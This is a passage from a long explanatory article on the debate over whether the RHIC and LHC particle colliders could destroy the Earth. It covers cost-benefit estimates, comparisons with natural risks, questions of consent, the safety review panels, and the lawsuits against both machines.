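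Kent proposed that governments agree on limits on risk before anyone plans a hypothetically dangerous experiment. Otherwise, assurances that a risk is "fairly low" can look like public relations for a decision already made. He credited a related warning to the physicist Francesco Calogero, whose 2000 paper was called *Might a laboratory experiment now being planned destroy planet Earth?* Calogero wrote that handling such questions poorly damages the credibility of all scientists, including those who had nothing to do with the experiment.

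### Posner's cost-benefit analysis

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, tried to weigh the benefits against the risk in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). *Anti-Prognostication* (Stone, 2005) sets out Posner's figures for RHIC, which cover ten years and discount future sums at 3 per cent a year.

| Item | Value over ten years |
|---|---|
| Construction | $0.6 billion |
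| Operation, at $130 million a year | $1.1 billion |
| Expected cost of extinction, at $60 million a year | $0.5 billion |
| **Total cost** | **$2.2 billion** |
| **Benefits, at $250 million a year** | **$2.1 billion** |

Including the risk of extinction changes RHIC's result from a gain of $400 million to a loss of $100 million, and Posner concluded that RHIC should close, at least temporarily.

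He got the $60 million by multiplying $600 trillion, his figure for the loss of humanity, by a yearly probability of 1 in 10 million, which he assumed for the sake of argument. To get the $600 trillion, he doubled the world's population of six billion as a rough allowance for future people and valued each life at $50,000.

Economists usually estimate the value of a life from how much money people want for bearing a small risk of death. If workers want an extra $7,000 to accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, the implied value of a life is $7 million, which was about the average estimate for rich countries. Posner argued that the value falls for much smaller risks because people hardly notice such risks and ask for little or nothing to bear them. According to Hemel, in *The End of the World As We Know It?*, the philosopher Peter Singer called this "bizarre". Hemel found it more intuitive, since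 at some point people stop paying for slightly better seat belts.

Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, rejected using a lower value per life for very small risks. Standard models predict that the value stays constant once the risk is below about 1 in 1,000. People do tend to ignore very small risks, but they exaggerate those they find unfamiliar, dreadful or beyond their control, and the end of the world has all three qualities. Posner's method also gives strange results. For an asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people, a likelier event, he used $2 million a life. That makes the loss of a quarter of humanity $3 quadrillion, five times his figure for the death of everyone.

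Parson's main complaint was that the other numbers are so "labile" that reasonable changes to them reverse the verdict. Posner himself thought the benefits of RHIC might be close to zero. If the benefits were $200 million a year instead of $250 million, the collider would fail the cost-benefit test even with no risk of extinction. If the risk were 1 in 500 million a year, the upper limit from the supernova argument, its expected cost over ten years would fall to $10 million.

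Posner's probability may also combine a ten-year risk with a one-year risk. Parson describes it as an interpolation between the estimates from the two safety studies, which Hemel gives as 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 500 million. The first figure matches the Brookhaven panel's ceiling for ten years of RHIC, while the second matches Dar and colleagues' ceiling for one year. Per year, the ceilings are 1 in 5 million and 1 in 500 million, and the midpoint in powers of ten is 1 in 50 million. At that risk, RHIC would have a gain of about $300 million.

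Another problem with using the calculation to close RHIC is that Brookhaven had already spent the $600 million on construction, and closing the collider would not recover it. On Posner's own figures, each further year of running would bring $250 million in benefits, against $130 million in operating costs and $60 million in risk, so his calculation, though an argument against building RHIC, is not an argument for shutting it down.

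One can work out how high the probability would have to be to change the decision, without guessing what it is. The table does this with Posner's costs and benefits.

| Value placed on the loss of humanity | Yearly risk above which RHIC was not worth building | Yearly risk above which it was not worth running once built |
|---|---|---|
| $600 trillion (Posner) | 8×10^-8 | 2×10^-7 |
| 40 to 100 times more, Parson's range for conventional values of a life | 8×10^-10 to 2×10^-9 | 2×10^-9 to 5×10^-9 |
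| Kent's 10^17 future lives at $50,000 each | 10^-14 | 2×10^-14 |

The supernova ceiling of 2×10^-9 a year is low enough in the first row, borderline in the second and 100,000 times too high in the last. The answer therefore depends more on the value given to future people than on any of the financial figures. Posner's economics offers little help in choosing that value. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years, but counting all future lives equally would require the present generation to sacrifice almost everything for them.

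More generally, Martin and Pindyck (2014) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that simple cost-benefit analysis does not work when applied separately to each of the many possible catastrophes society faces at once. Posner conceded that his method might not work for a planned upgrade that would raise RHIC's collision rate as much as 40-fold, because nobody knew the probabilities, costs or benefits well enough. He recommended postponing the upgrade to allow more research.

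Parson thought the exercise was useful because it forced people to ask what the public gains from a collider and to accept that the public has a say. But he doubted that any such calculation would settle the matter, because the choice is between prudence and the pursuit of knowledge, and people differ deeply in their commitment to each. *Risky Business*, Slate's review of Posner's book, similarly concluded that disputes over values should be resolved by politics, not experts.

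### Rees's one in 50 million

Opponents of the LHC used one of these probabilities, citing the astronomer Martin Rees's book *Our Final Century* (2003) for a 1 in 50 million chance that the machine would cause a catastrophe. Rees later said that people had misquoted his book, and referred them to CERN's safety study.

The number equals the upper limit that Dar and colleagues put on the risk from ten years of gold collisions at RHIC. It was not an estimate of the risk itself, and it did not apply to the LHC, for which the same method gave a much higher limit.

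Rees returned to the subject in *On the Future* (2018). *This astronomer fears a physics experiment could swallow up the entire universe* (Powell, 2018) quotes him as writing that some physicists had raised the possibility that accelerators could destroy the Earth or even the universe. When similar articles spread, the physicist Freya Blekman told Gizmodo that the scenario was "effectively impossible" and that earlier accelerators and the LHC had already excluded it. Neither statement includes a numerical probability.

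### When nobody can measure the probability

Nobody can measure the probability that RHIC would destroy the Earth by repeating the experiment, as a casino can measure the chance of a roulette number by spinning the wheel many times. That probability can only be a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person should be given the evidence, and informed people disagree about it by many powers of ten.

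Some physicists concluded that there was nothing to calculate. John Huth, who chaired Harvard's physics department, told Hemel that the risk was "for all intents and purposes, zero". His colleague Gary Feldman said that weighing risks against benefits doesn't help when the risk is that close to zero. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, thought that unreasonable fears would ease if scientists and the public communicated better.

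Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, answered that physicists have been this certain before. In the late nineteenth century, they would have thought it impossible for space and time to curve or for anyone to build a laser. The comparison shows that confident physicists can be wrong about what is possible, but it is weaker evidence of danger, because the discovery of relativity and quantum mechanics did not make any harmless nineteenth-century experiment a threat to the planet.

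If De Rújula was right that multiplying such a probability by the world's population is meaningless, then Kent's 120 deaths and Posner's $60 million a year are meaningless too. But the original reassurance also fails, because a probability too uncertain to multiply by six billion is too uncertain to call small enough. The laboratories could not consistently tell the public that a probability of 2×10^-8 was safe and then object when someone used it to calculate expected deaths.

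The revised Brookhaven review avoided this inconsistency by relying on theory and naming no acceptable level of risk. That position is coherent and probably the strongest available, but it requires the public to trust the physicists' judgement without a number, which Glashow and Wilson had already said was not enough.

Another response is to keep the probability as a range. The supernova bound puts the expected deaths somewhere between zero and 120. Kent would accept the bottom of that range and reject the top, so the bound alone doesn't settle whether to run the collider, though it can still settle cheaper decisions. On Posner's figures, closing RHIC would lose $120 million a year in benefits net of operating costs, which is worthwhile only if the yearly risk is above about 1 in 5 million. A safety study costing $1 million a year is worthwhile if it has at least a 1 in 600 million chance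 each year of preventing the disaster. That chance is smaller than the risk of the disaster, because the study would have to find a real danger in time for someone to act on it.

The case for doing more research before starting RHIC is therefore much stronger than the case for never starting it, and it holds for a much wider range of estimates of the probability of disaster. Parson guessed that the safety assessments and any delay to RHIC's opening had cost between $100,000 and a few million dollars, compared with the $600 million it cost to build the machine.

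## Does it matter morally that nature runs the same collisions?

People usually judge whether a risk is small enough by comparing it with something else, and for colliders the obvious comparison is with nature. Cosmic rays make similar collisions all the time, and asteroids threaten the Earth whether or not anyone builds an accelerator. People can use such facts to make three different arguments. The first is that a disaster is unlikely, because the natural collisions have done no harm. The second is that a collider is acceptable if it is less dangerous than some natural hazard. The third is that a collider adds almost nothing to an existing danger.

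Inferring that a disaster is unlikely does not require a view on whether natural risks are acceptable. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study, describes physicists citing the Moon's survival as evidence that accelerators are safe. If astronomers had instead found that cosmic rays destroyed moons, the same reasoning would have given physicists an excellent reason not to build RHIC, even though those collisions were natural.

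Jaffe and colleagues used the natural collisions only as evidence and declined to say how large a risk was acceptable. But they wrote that they saw no reason to delay RHIC's start, and that recommendation depended on a judgement about acceptable risk as well as on physics. The judgement was easy for them because they believed theory excluded the danger. Anyone who relied only on the evidence from natural collisions needed a threshold for acceptable risk, and some people at Brookhaven and CERN considered basing one on the risk from asteroids.

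### The asteroid test

Kent calls this reasoning the argument of dominant risk. In its simplest form, a new artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risks people already face. A narrower version compares the new risk only with natural risks that nobody can currently avoid. Stricter variants of both require the new risk to be very small in comparison.

A large asteroid impact was the greatest natural extinction risk that scientists could estimate reasonably well. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, which is a risk of 10^-8 a year. Kent divided this by ten because humans might survive the impact. The "asteroid test" therefore accepts an artificial extinction risk below about 10^-9 a year. According to Kent, several people involved in policy at the two laboratories discussed versions of this test as a possible justification for the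 published strangelet bounds, including in a Brookhaven memo of February 2000.

The table applies the test to those bounds, spreading each ten-year ceiling evenly over the ten years.

| Evidence behind the ceiling | Ceiling on RHIC's yearly risk | Compared with 10^-9 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Moon's survival, most favourable assumptions | 2×10^-12 | 500 times lower |
| Rate of supernovae | 2×10^-9 | twice as high |
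| Moon's survival, intermediate assumptions | 2×10^-7 | 200 times higher |
| Moon's survival, weakest revised figure | 10^-6 | 1,000 times higher |

The supernova ceiling fails narrowly. It would pass if a 10-kilometre asteroid were certain to kill everyone, because the threshold would then be 10^-8. The verdict on RHIC therefore depends partly on how likely people are to survive an asteroid impact, which is unrelated to RHIC.

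The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's *Fallacies of risk* (2004) lists ten errors that are common in public debates about risk. One is the sheer size fallacy, which is to argue that people should accept Y because they accept X and Y is a smaller risk. Curry (2013) quotes Hansson's account of it at length in a blog post. One of Hansson's examples is telling someone to accept exposure to a chemical because it is less dangerous than lightning. Comparing two risks can directly guide a decision only if they are alternatives in that decision, and nobody has a choice between the chemical and lightning.

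The alternatives for RHIC were to run it at once, do more research first, begin with cautious trial experiments, or not run it. None of these would have changed the chance of an asteroid impact. Hansson adds that people rarely accept a risk by itself. They accept it as part of a package that includes its benefits, or put up with it because they have no choice, and neither shows that another risk of the same size is acceptable.

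Kent imagined an industry that killed 10,000 people a year who had not chosen the risk, and defended itself by pointing out how many people die of natural causes. Nearly everyone now alive will die within 120 years, which for six billion people averages 50 million deaths a year. The industry would add only one death for every 5,000 that would happen anyway, but Kent doubted that this excuse would win much sympathy. He also noted that people could take measures against asteroids with current or foreseeable technology. If they did, the threshold would fall, and a collider that had passed the test could fail it without any change to the machine.

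A supporter of the test could reply that it measures which risks people are content to ignore. Governments have long lived with the asteroid risk without great alarm, which suggests that they consider 10^-9 a year too small to worry about. But a government may leave a natural risk alone only because it thinks removing it would cost too much. Its inaction is therefore weak evidence of which new risks it would be willing to create.

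Kent thought the question deserved a more careful discussion than he had given it, and he acknowledged that many thoughtful people found some version of the test reasonable. He concluded that nobody could legitimately use it to justify a catastrophe risk unless it clearly had near-consensus support.

### Comparing colliders with all natural risks

Asteroids are only one natural hazard, so the test might seem fairer if it used the total risk from all of them. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculated a ceiling on that total from the length of time that humans have existed. If the yearly rate of natural extinction is μ, the chance of surviving for t years is

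e^(−μt),

which is the same formula that gives the cosmic-ray bounds. Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If μ were 1 in 87,000, the chance of lasting that long would be one in ten. If it were 1 in 14,000, the chance would be one in a million. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the one-in-ten ceiling to 1 in 870,000 a year.

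The calculation relies on our own survival, so an observation selection effect could bias it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled several ways a species might develop the ability to study its past. If this happens by chance in a single step, the bias changes the upper limits by less than a factor of two, because species that happened to survive in a dangerous world would usually have developed the ability early and would have only a short history to study. The bias becomes severe only if early development is almost impossible, which they considered implausible.

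But an upper limit on the natural risk can't show that a collider is less dangerous than nature. That would take a lower limit on the natural risk that is higher than the upper limit on the collider's risk. The upper limit on RHIC's risk derived from supernovae is nearly 6,000 times lower than 1 in 87,000 a year, but RHIC could still be more dangerous than nature, because our survival for 200,000 years is also compatible with a natural risk far below RHIC's limit.

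The extinction rates of other species provide actual estimates of natural risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite rates for mammals as high as 1.8 extinctions per million species per year. Species in the human lineage lasted a median of about 970,000 years, after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Both figures suggest a risk of roughly one in a million a year. Using that as the threshold would make the test 1,000 times looser, and even RHIC's weakest lunar ceiling, which allows 6,000 expected deaths a year, would roughly pass. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, so their natural risk is probably lower.

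The version of the argument that counts every existing risk has a worse problem, because it includes dangers people have created. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, which would put the risk of extinction that year at 1 in 3,000 or more. A rule that permitted any smaller risk would have allowed almost any experiment in 1962 because two governments had made the world more dangerous.

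### How much a collider adds

Ellis and colleagues estimated that nature has already carried out the equivalent of 10^31 complete LHC programmes, and that the universe carries out another 3×10^13 every second. The current rate adds nothing to the evidence of safety, which comes from past collisions, but it suggests a different reassurance, that one more programme can hardly matter.

For vacuum decay, the LHC adds almost nothing to whatever danger cosmic rays already pose. A bubble of new vacuum would be just as deadly whether a collider or a cosmic ray had started it, and it could reach us from very far away. Natural collisions in the visible universe match the LHC's whole planned programme about 30 trillion times a second. Many of them are so distant that a bubble would take billions of years to arrive, if it ever did. But dividing the total by about 10^11 galaxies still leaves roughly 300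 LHC programmes a second in the Milky Way alone, and a bubble from most of the Milky Way would arrive within 100,000 years.

The result is very different for a disaster that would affect only the Earth. Cosmic rays have produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth in 4.5 billion years, or one every 45,000 years. (Ellis and colleagues' unrounded figures give about one every 15,000 years.) The LHC would complete a programme in about ten years. Even if every natural collision on Earth were as dangerous as one in the machine, the LHC would raise the danger more than a thousandfold while it ran.

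Natural collisions can be good evidence that a collider is safe even if the collider would add greatly to any danger that existed. The magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole, is an example. In some theories, monopoles would make protons and neutrons decay, so one that stopped inside the Earth could keep destroying nuclei. Ellis and colleagues explain that a monopole's large magnetic charge would make the Earth stop it even if a cosmic ray had produced it at high speed. The speed objection therefore doesn't apply, and the Earth's survival is good evidence that monopoles are harmless. But if they were dangerous after all, the LHC would produce them at more than 1,000 times the rate cosmic rays do.

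The LHC's share of the collisions looks small again over a long enough period. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, cosmic rays will produce the equivalent of about 20,000 more LHC programmes in that time, so one extra would add only about 0.005 per cent. But the people alive when the collider runs would naturally be exposed only to the collisions that happen during their own lives. Over 80 years, that amounts to about a 560th of a programme, and the LHC adds a whole one.

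The argument from small addition fails for slow strangelets and neutral black holes. Cosmic rays leave few or none of these objects inside the Earth, so if they were dangerous, the collider would create nearly all of the danger. The survival of a distant white dwarf can help show that black holes are harmless, but the cosmic rays hitting that star pose no risk to us, so the LHC would not be adding to an existing risk.

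A small proportional increase can also be large in absolute terms, as with the industry that kills 10,000 people a year. The argument works for vacuum decay because the total natural risk is small too. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age to estimate that sterilising catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years, and the LHC would add a minute fraction to that.

Hansson's list of errors also includes a "fallacy of naturalness", and appeals to cosmic rays can easily lead people into it. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* describes people as less afraid of natural risks, such as radiation from the sun, than of human-made ones, such as radiation from nuclear power. Someone who learns that cosmic rays make the same collisions as the LHC may find this comforting simply because cosmic rays are natural. But asteroid impacts are natural too, and the comfort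 is justified only because the collisions have not caused a catastrophe.

### Choosing a risk for other people

A risk might be harder to justify when people create it, even if natural risks aren't acceptable just because they are natural. *Seven Myths of Risk* (Hansson, 2000) argues that risks "are taken, run, or imposed" rather than simply existing. Risking a stranger's life to make a fortune is a different act from risking your own, even if the probability of death is the same. Risk analysts tend to ask how large a risk is, while members of the public often object to risking a catastrophe at all, even an improbable one.

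Hansson proposed that everyone has a prima facie moral right not to be put at risk by other people's actions. Such a right can be outweighed, but he thought that, except in unusual cases, only the person's own interest should outweigh it. On this view, someone has to give good reasons for exposing each person on Earth to RHIC's risk, not just show that the risk is acceptable in general.

Nobody could have asked six billion people for their consent, and future generations cannot give it. If consent had to be unanimous, one refusal would stop any collider. A workable consent requirement would have to be weaker. For instance, laboratories might have to publish their reasons and give people or their representatives time to object.

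An earlier accelerator did not meet even that standard. In the 1970s, physicists at what is now Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory considered whether their new machine, the Bevalac, might create an abnormally dense form of nuclear matter that would grow until it consumed the Earth. Kapusta, then a graduate student at Berkeley, reports that a committee met behind closed doors to discuss the danger. Its reassuring one-page report is dated May 1979, about five years after experiments with light nuclei began and two years before the laboratory accelerated uranium. The report was never widely circulated, even among physicists, and when Kapusta asked the director's office for a copy, a search found no record of it.

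Kapusta writes that no one seriously believed such a disaster could happen. If that judgment was right, the Bevalac put nobody in danger, but people outside the laboratory had no chance to check the reasons for it. Hansson points out that for a non-expert, the main part of the risk may be that the experts are wrong. A physicist who is certain that the risk is zero sees no need to ask permission, but the public has to decide whether to trust that certainty.

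It also matters who benefits. Hansson gives the example of a polluting factory whose neighbours bear all the health risk but receive only a small share of the income. A collider is fairer in one respect, because a disaster would kill the physicists along with everyone else. Their willingness to run it is a sign that they believe it is safe. But physicists gain far more from the results than most people do, so they might reasonably accept a risk that others would refuse.

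Nobody would be to blame if an unstoppable asteroid hit the Earth, but the people who run a collider would be responsible for what it did, and they could avoid the risk by leaving it off. This difference is smaller if people can deflect asteroids, since those who could have prevented an impact and did nothing would also bear some responsibility. Even so, many people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one.

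### If only the size of the risk counts

The opposing view is that a death is equally bad whether an asteroid or an accelerator causes it. Hansson describes the method that follows from this, which is standard in risk analysis and resembles utilitarian ethics. It adds up all the risks and benefits, whoever they fall on, and compares the totals. If governments treat human-made risks more strictly than natural ones of the same size, they may spend more money to save fewer lives. Cancelling an experiment also affects people without their consent, because some might have benefited from its discoveries.

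Supporters of this view can add that Hansson's right is hard to apply to ordinary life. Every driver exposes strangers to some risk, usually for the driver's own benefit. But most people gain from a system in which everyone may drive, so one can justify the risk to each of them. Someone who will never use the results of particle physics gets much less in return for the risk from a collider.

Counting only the size of the risk does not support the asteroid test either. Someone who weighs total risks against total benefits has no need to consider how often asteroids hit the Earth. They would reject a useless experiment with a risk of 10^-10 a year, and might accept a risk of 10^-8 from one that was likely to save many lives.

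The two views differ over what happened after the Brookhaven panel revised its review in 2000. The revision changed the argument for RHIC's safety but not the machine. If only the size of the risk counts, the revision mattered only if it should have changed someone's estimate. Kent, who believed that the original review had helped RHIC win approval, knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek authorisation again or publicise the new version, and thought it should have done both. If consent matters, the laboratory had a duty to do so even if RHIC was perfectly safe, because the government had acted on the public's behalf after hearing claims that the panel later withdrew.

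If only the size of the risk matters, the case for running RHIC depends on how far one trusts the theory of strangelets. If the theory is right, the risk was zero and the knowledge gained justified running the collider. The case for the LHC depends much less on trusting theory because of the evidence from white dwarfs, at least for black holes heavy enough for the usual theory to apply.

If consent also matters, laboratories must also publish their reasoning, answer their critics and remove any risk they easily can. CERN did much better at this than Berkeley. Its 2008 review was public before the LHC's first collisions, and outsiders such as Plaga could challenge the calculations. His proposal to raise the energy in steps deserved serious consideration even from physicists who thought the danger imaginary, because the people it was meant to protect had not chosen to rely on those physicists'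 judgement.

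## Who authorised the colliders, and could anyone have stopped them?

The US Department of Energy owned RHIC, paid for it and regulated its safety. At CERN, the member states made the decision by voting in the Council. When people asked whether the machines might destroy the Earth, the laboratories chose the experts who replied. Between 1999 and 2012, judges in the United States and Europe rejected opponents' attempts to stop either collider, mostly without considering the physics.

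### The panel for RHIC

On 14 May 1999, before *Scientific American* printed his letter about black holes, Walter Wagner sued in federal court in San Francisco to halt RHIC. Marburger convened his four physicists in July, and they finished by the end of September. Brookhaven National Laboratory celebrated the collider's commissioning on 4 October and published its *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999) two days later. In it Jaffe, who chaired the panel, said there were no credible mechanisms for a catastrophe and added, "Accordingly, we see no reason to delay RHIC operation."

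While the panel was still working, Jaffe explained Marburger's position to MIT's student newspaper, in an interview that Johnson quotes. If someone raises an "absurd" safety question, Jaffe said, a director can ignore it and look careless, or appoint a panel and make people think the danger is real. Marburger had decided that looking careless would hurt the laboratory more.

Busza, Jaffe and Wilczek were at MIT and Sandweiss was at Yale. But Posner pointed out that each of them either planned to take part in RHIC's experiments or wanted its results for his own theoretical work. This interest could hardly have led them to hide a danger they believed in, since they would have died with everyone else, but it could have made them quick to accept a reassuring interpretation of their numbers. The first version of the review, which described an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the risk as comfortable,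 is consistent with that.

Several critics accused the panel of writing to reassure people. Calogero, who had accepted the Nobel Peace Prize on behalf of the Pugwash disarmament conferences, thought the risk was tiny but wrote that the physicists involved seemed more concerned with public relations than with complete objectivity. Rees made a similar charge in his book. The blogger Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was not worried about colliders either, thought everyone knew in advance what the RHIC report had to conclude. He contrasted it with LA-602, the Los Alamos report on igniting the air, which ended with a request for further work.

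The panel's conduct partly answers this. Even in the first version of its report, it acknowledged that the Moon's survival sets no limit under the most pessimistic assumptions, and it withdrew its mistaken remarks within eight months. The two groups of 1999 also exposed gaps in each other's arguments, although Johnson notes that CERN, where Dar and colleagues did their work, was planning similar collisions. So people with a stake in an experiment can evidently find faults, at least in each other's papers.

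Brookhaven did less well at publicising the corrections. The revised review appeared in May 2000, and RHIC made its first collisions in June. As Kent complained, the laboratory neither sought fresh approval nor publicised the new version, and in 2003 its website still carried the old one. A later Brookhaven web page, *Black Holes at RHIC?*, repeats the 1999 conclusion and omits the revision. It also quotes Marburger's argument that nature has made comparable collisions for billions of years without disaster, although the panel had by then said that such evidence was never central to its case.

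RHIC also went beyond its safety review, which assumed ten years of gold collisions at the original rate. It ran for 25 years, collided copper and uranium nuclei as well, and reached many times the planned collision rate. A ceiling on the risk rises in proportion to the number of collisions. At 40 times the original rate, the most that Posner expected from the upgrade, the supernova ceiling for ten years would rise from 2×10^-8 to 8×10^-7. By Kent's method of counting, the maximum number of expected deaths would rise from 120 to 4,800.

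Johnson reported that, as of 2016, nobody had carried out a new safety assessment. In January 2014 Brookhaven told him and his colleague Michael Baram that the programme was safe because earlier collisions had caused no problem. That reasoning does not rule out a disaster that would take many years to become apparent. RHIC's measurements had meanwhile made strangelets look less likely, so a new review would probably have been reassuring. However, it would have had to use different arguments from the old one.

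### CERN's reviewers

CERN's first safety group for the LHC reported in 2003. Its six members included Madsen, whose calculations had strengthened the theoretical case against strangelets. In 2007 CERN asked Ellis and four other theorists to update the work. All five gave their address as CERN's theory division, although Tkachev's permanent post was at an institute in Moscow. None of them worked on the LHC's experiments. But Mangano also co-wrote the white-dwarf calculation, the review's main new evidence, so the group was partly assessing one of its own members' work.

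The president of CERN's Council then asked the CERN Scientific Policy Committee, a body of outside scientists that advises the Council, for an independent opinion on the review and on Giddings and Mangano's paper. Five members examined both documents: Peter Braun-Munzinger, Matteo Cavalli-Sforza, Gerard 't Hooft (who shared the 1999 Nobel Prize in Physics), Bryan Webber and Fabio Zwirner. The full committee of 20 unanimously approved their conclusion that there was no basis for concern. The five reviewers also noted that the white-dwarf argument would need further work before it could cover colliders of much higher energy.

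Physicists outside CERN then endorsed the review. The executive committee of the American Physical Society's Division of Particles and Fields wrote that it showed there was "nothing to fear from particles created at the LHC". A committee of German particle physicists published an open letter with a similar message. *Physical Review D* published Giddings and Mangano's paper in August 2008, and the *Journal of Physics G* published the review on 5 September.

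*Das LHC-Projekt am CERN* (Lübbert, 2008) also examined the collider's possible environmental effects, for the German parliament's research service. Lübbert, a physicist, finished the paper ten days after CERN released its review. A research service can't stop a collider, but it gives legislators advice from someone the laboratory did not choose.

CERN's process was better than Brookhaven's, because a second group checked the first group's work and specialist journals reviewed the calculations before the machine ran. But nobody had the job of finding fault with the safety case. Kent had objected that theoretical physicists and administrators developed Brookhaven's criteria for going ahead, without risk professionals or broader representatives of the public, and the same was largely true at CERN. The schedule also left little room for a change of mind, as CERN released the review on 20 June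 2008 and circulated the first beam in the finished machine 82 days later.

### Telling the public that the risk is zero

In 2007 Elizabeth Kolbert reported in the *New Yorker* that, according to CERN's chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, CERN officials were to say that the probability of destroying the world was zero, rather than very small.

Physicists had a reason to avoid calling the risk "very small", since someone who hears that phrase may imagine a number billions of times larger than the one intended. Frank Close, a physicist at Oxford, compared the chance of RHIC making a strangelet with winning the top lottery prize three weeks in succession. The trouble, he added, was that people believe this can happen. A ticket in the British lottery then had about a 1 in 14 million chance of the jackpot, so three wins in a row have a probability of about 1 in 3×10^21.

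But calling the risk "zero" leaves out the reasons for thinking so. Kent thought the risk at RHIC was zero if current theory was right. In 2007 CERN's published case that black holes were harmless relied on their evaporating at once, which nobody had observed. A year later the case also included evidence from white dwarfs, which made it stronger. People who had already heard that the risk was zero had no way to tell that the case had improved.

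Alarm about the LHC also did harm. Members of the LHC team received death threats, along with emails and phone calls demanding that they stop the experiment. On the day of the first beam, a 16-year-old girl in India killed herself after becoming distressed by doomsday predictions on a television news channel. Opponents' arguments were sometimes much worse than anything in the safety reports. Wagner told *The Daily Show* in 2009 that the LHC had a 50 per cent chance of destroying the Earth, because it would either happen or not.

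A laboratory facing claims like these has good reason to speak firmly, but it can also explain its argument. CERN did both in its 2008 public summary, which described what would happen to stable black holes that struck dense stars.

### What the courts decided

CERN is an intergovernmental organisation and largely immune from suits in national courts, so opponents of the LHC mainly turned to the governments and agencies that supported it.

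| Court | What the plaintiffs wanted | What the court decided | Did it examine the physics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal court, San Francisco (suit filed 1999) | An order stopping RHIC | Dismissed the suit, but allowed Wagner to refile with new information | No |
| Federal court, New York (suit filed 2000) | An order stopping RHIC | Dismissed the suit because San Francisco was the proper forum | No |
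| Federal court, Hawaii (2008), and appeal court (2010) | A delay to the LHC until someone showed it was safe | No jurisdiction; on appeal, no credible threat of harm | No hearing of the evidence |
| European Court of Human Rights (2008) | A halt to the LHC | Refused on the day of filing | No |
| German Constitutional Court (2010) | A halt to the LHC | Complaint inadmissible | Cited scientific opinion |
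| Higher Administrative Court, Münster (2012) | Action against the LHC | Rejected the appeal | Relied on CERN's reports |

The San Francisco case came closest to an active scientific dispute. On 18 May 2000 H. Kimball Hansen, a retired astronomer from Brigham Young University, filed an affidavit supporting Wagner and calling the supernova argument "wholly faulty". In its revised review, which appeared the next day, the Brookhaven panel conceded that the supernova bound fails if strangelets live too briefly. A judge could therefore have examined a serious scientific question, but Johnson found that none of the RHIC litigation led to any meaningful review of whether the risk was acceptable.

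Wagner brought the Hawaii case in March 2008 with Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer. They sued CERN, the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory. They wanted CERN to keep the LHC off for four months after publishing its new safety review, and then until someone could show that it was reasonably safe by industry standards. The government called their fears "overly speculative and not credible". It also argued that they had sued too late, because American funding had begun by 1999 and the law allowed six years to sue. By that reasoning, the deadline passed in about 2005, only four years after theorists first suggested that the LHC might make black holes and three years before CERN published its main argument that stable ones were harmless.

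Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* reports that Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case because American courts had no jurisdiction over the LHC. The machine was not running at the time because it had broken down in September 2008. Its first collisions came in November 2009, so the breakdown caused a longer delay than the four months the plaintiffs had asked for.

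The plaintiffs lost their appeal in August 2010. Zyga (2010) reports in *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* that they had failed to show a "credible threat of harm", and that the United States did not control the LHC. The court reached the first conclusion, which concerns the danger itself, without a trial at which physicists could have given evidence.

In Europe, opponents went to the European Court of Human Rights and Germany's Constitutional Court, as *Der Weltuntergang juristisch* reported. Rössler led the group that applied to the human rights court on 26 August 2008, two weeks before the first beam. The court refused within a few hours, so it can't have examined the physics.

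The German complaint took much longer. A woman who feared that a black hole would swallow the Earth lost in court in Cologne two days before the LHC's first beam, and then again in Münster. In February 2010, three months after the LHC began colliding protons, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that she had not substantiated her complaint well enough for it to be admissible (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010). The court therefore did not have to weigh the constitutional right to life against the freedom of research. According to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the court found her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about" and added that scientists overwhelmingly saw no danger.

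Requiring a coherent account of the danger is reasonable, since otherwise anyone could halt any experiment by imagining a disaster. That requirement would not have excluded every collider case. The Brookhaven panel itself had described step by step how a strangelet might consume the Earth, and Plaga gave a worked calculation for his black holes, though physicists found serious faults in it.

The last German case ended in October 2012. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* quotes the justice ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia as saying that, in view of CERN's 2003 and 2008 reports, a hazard was impossible according to the state of science. The court came closer than any of the others to deciding the scientific question, but it did so by accepting reports that CERN had commissioned about its own machine, and few other sources could have given it a detailed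 answer.

### Why American law had no place for the question

Johnson (2016) examines why it is so hard to challenge a government experiment in court. Under sovereign immunity, people can sue a federal agency only where the government has consented. Wagner's San Francisco suit simply asked for a court order, citing a "risk of death", and the government invoked its immunity.

In 1946 Congress passed two laws that open agencies to lawsuits, and Johnson argues that neither suits a dangerous experiment. The Administrative Procedure Act mainly covers agencies that make rules or decide cases, for example on whether a refinery may emit a pollutant. One provision requires judges to set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" actions, while another excludes from review decisions that the law leaves to an agency's discretion. Courts disagree about how the two fit together, so a judge could cite the first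 to review a collider or the second to decline.

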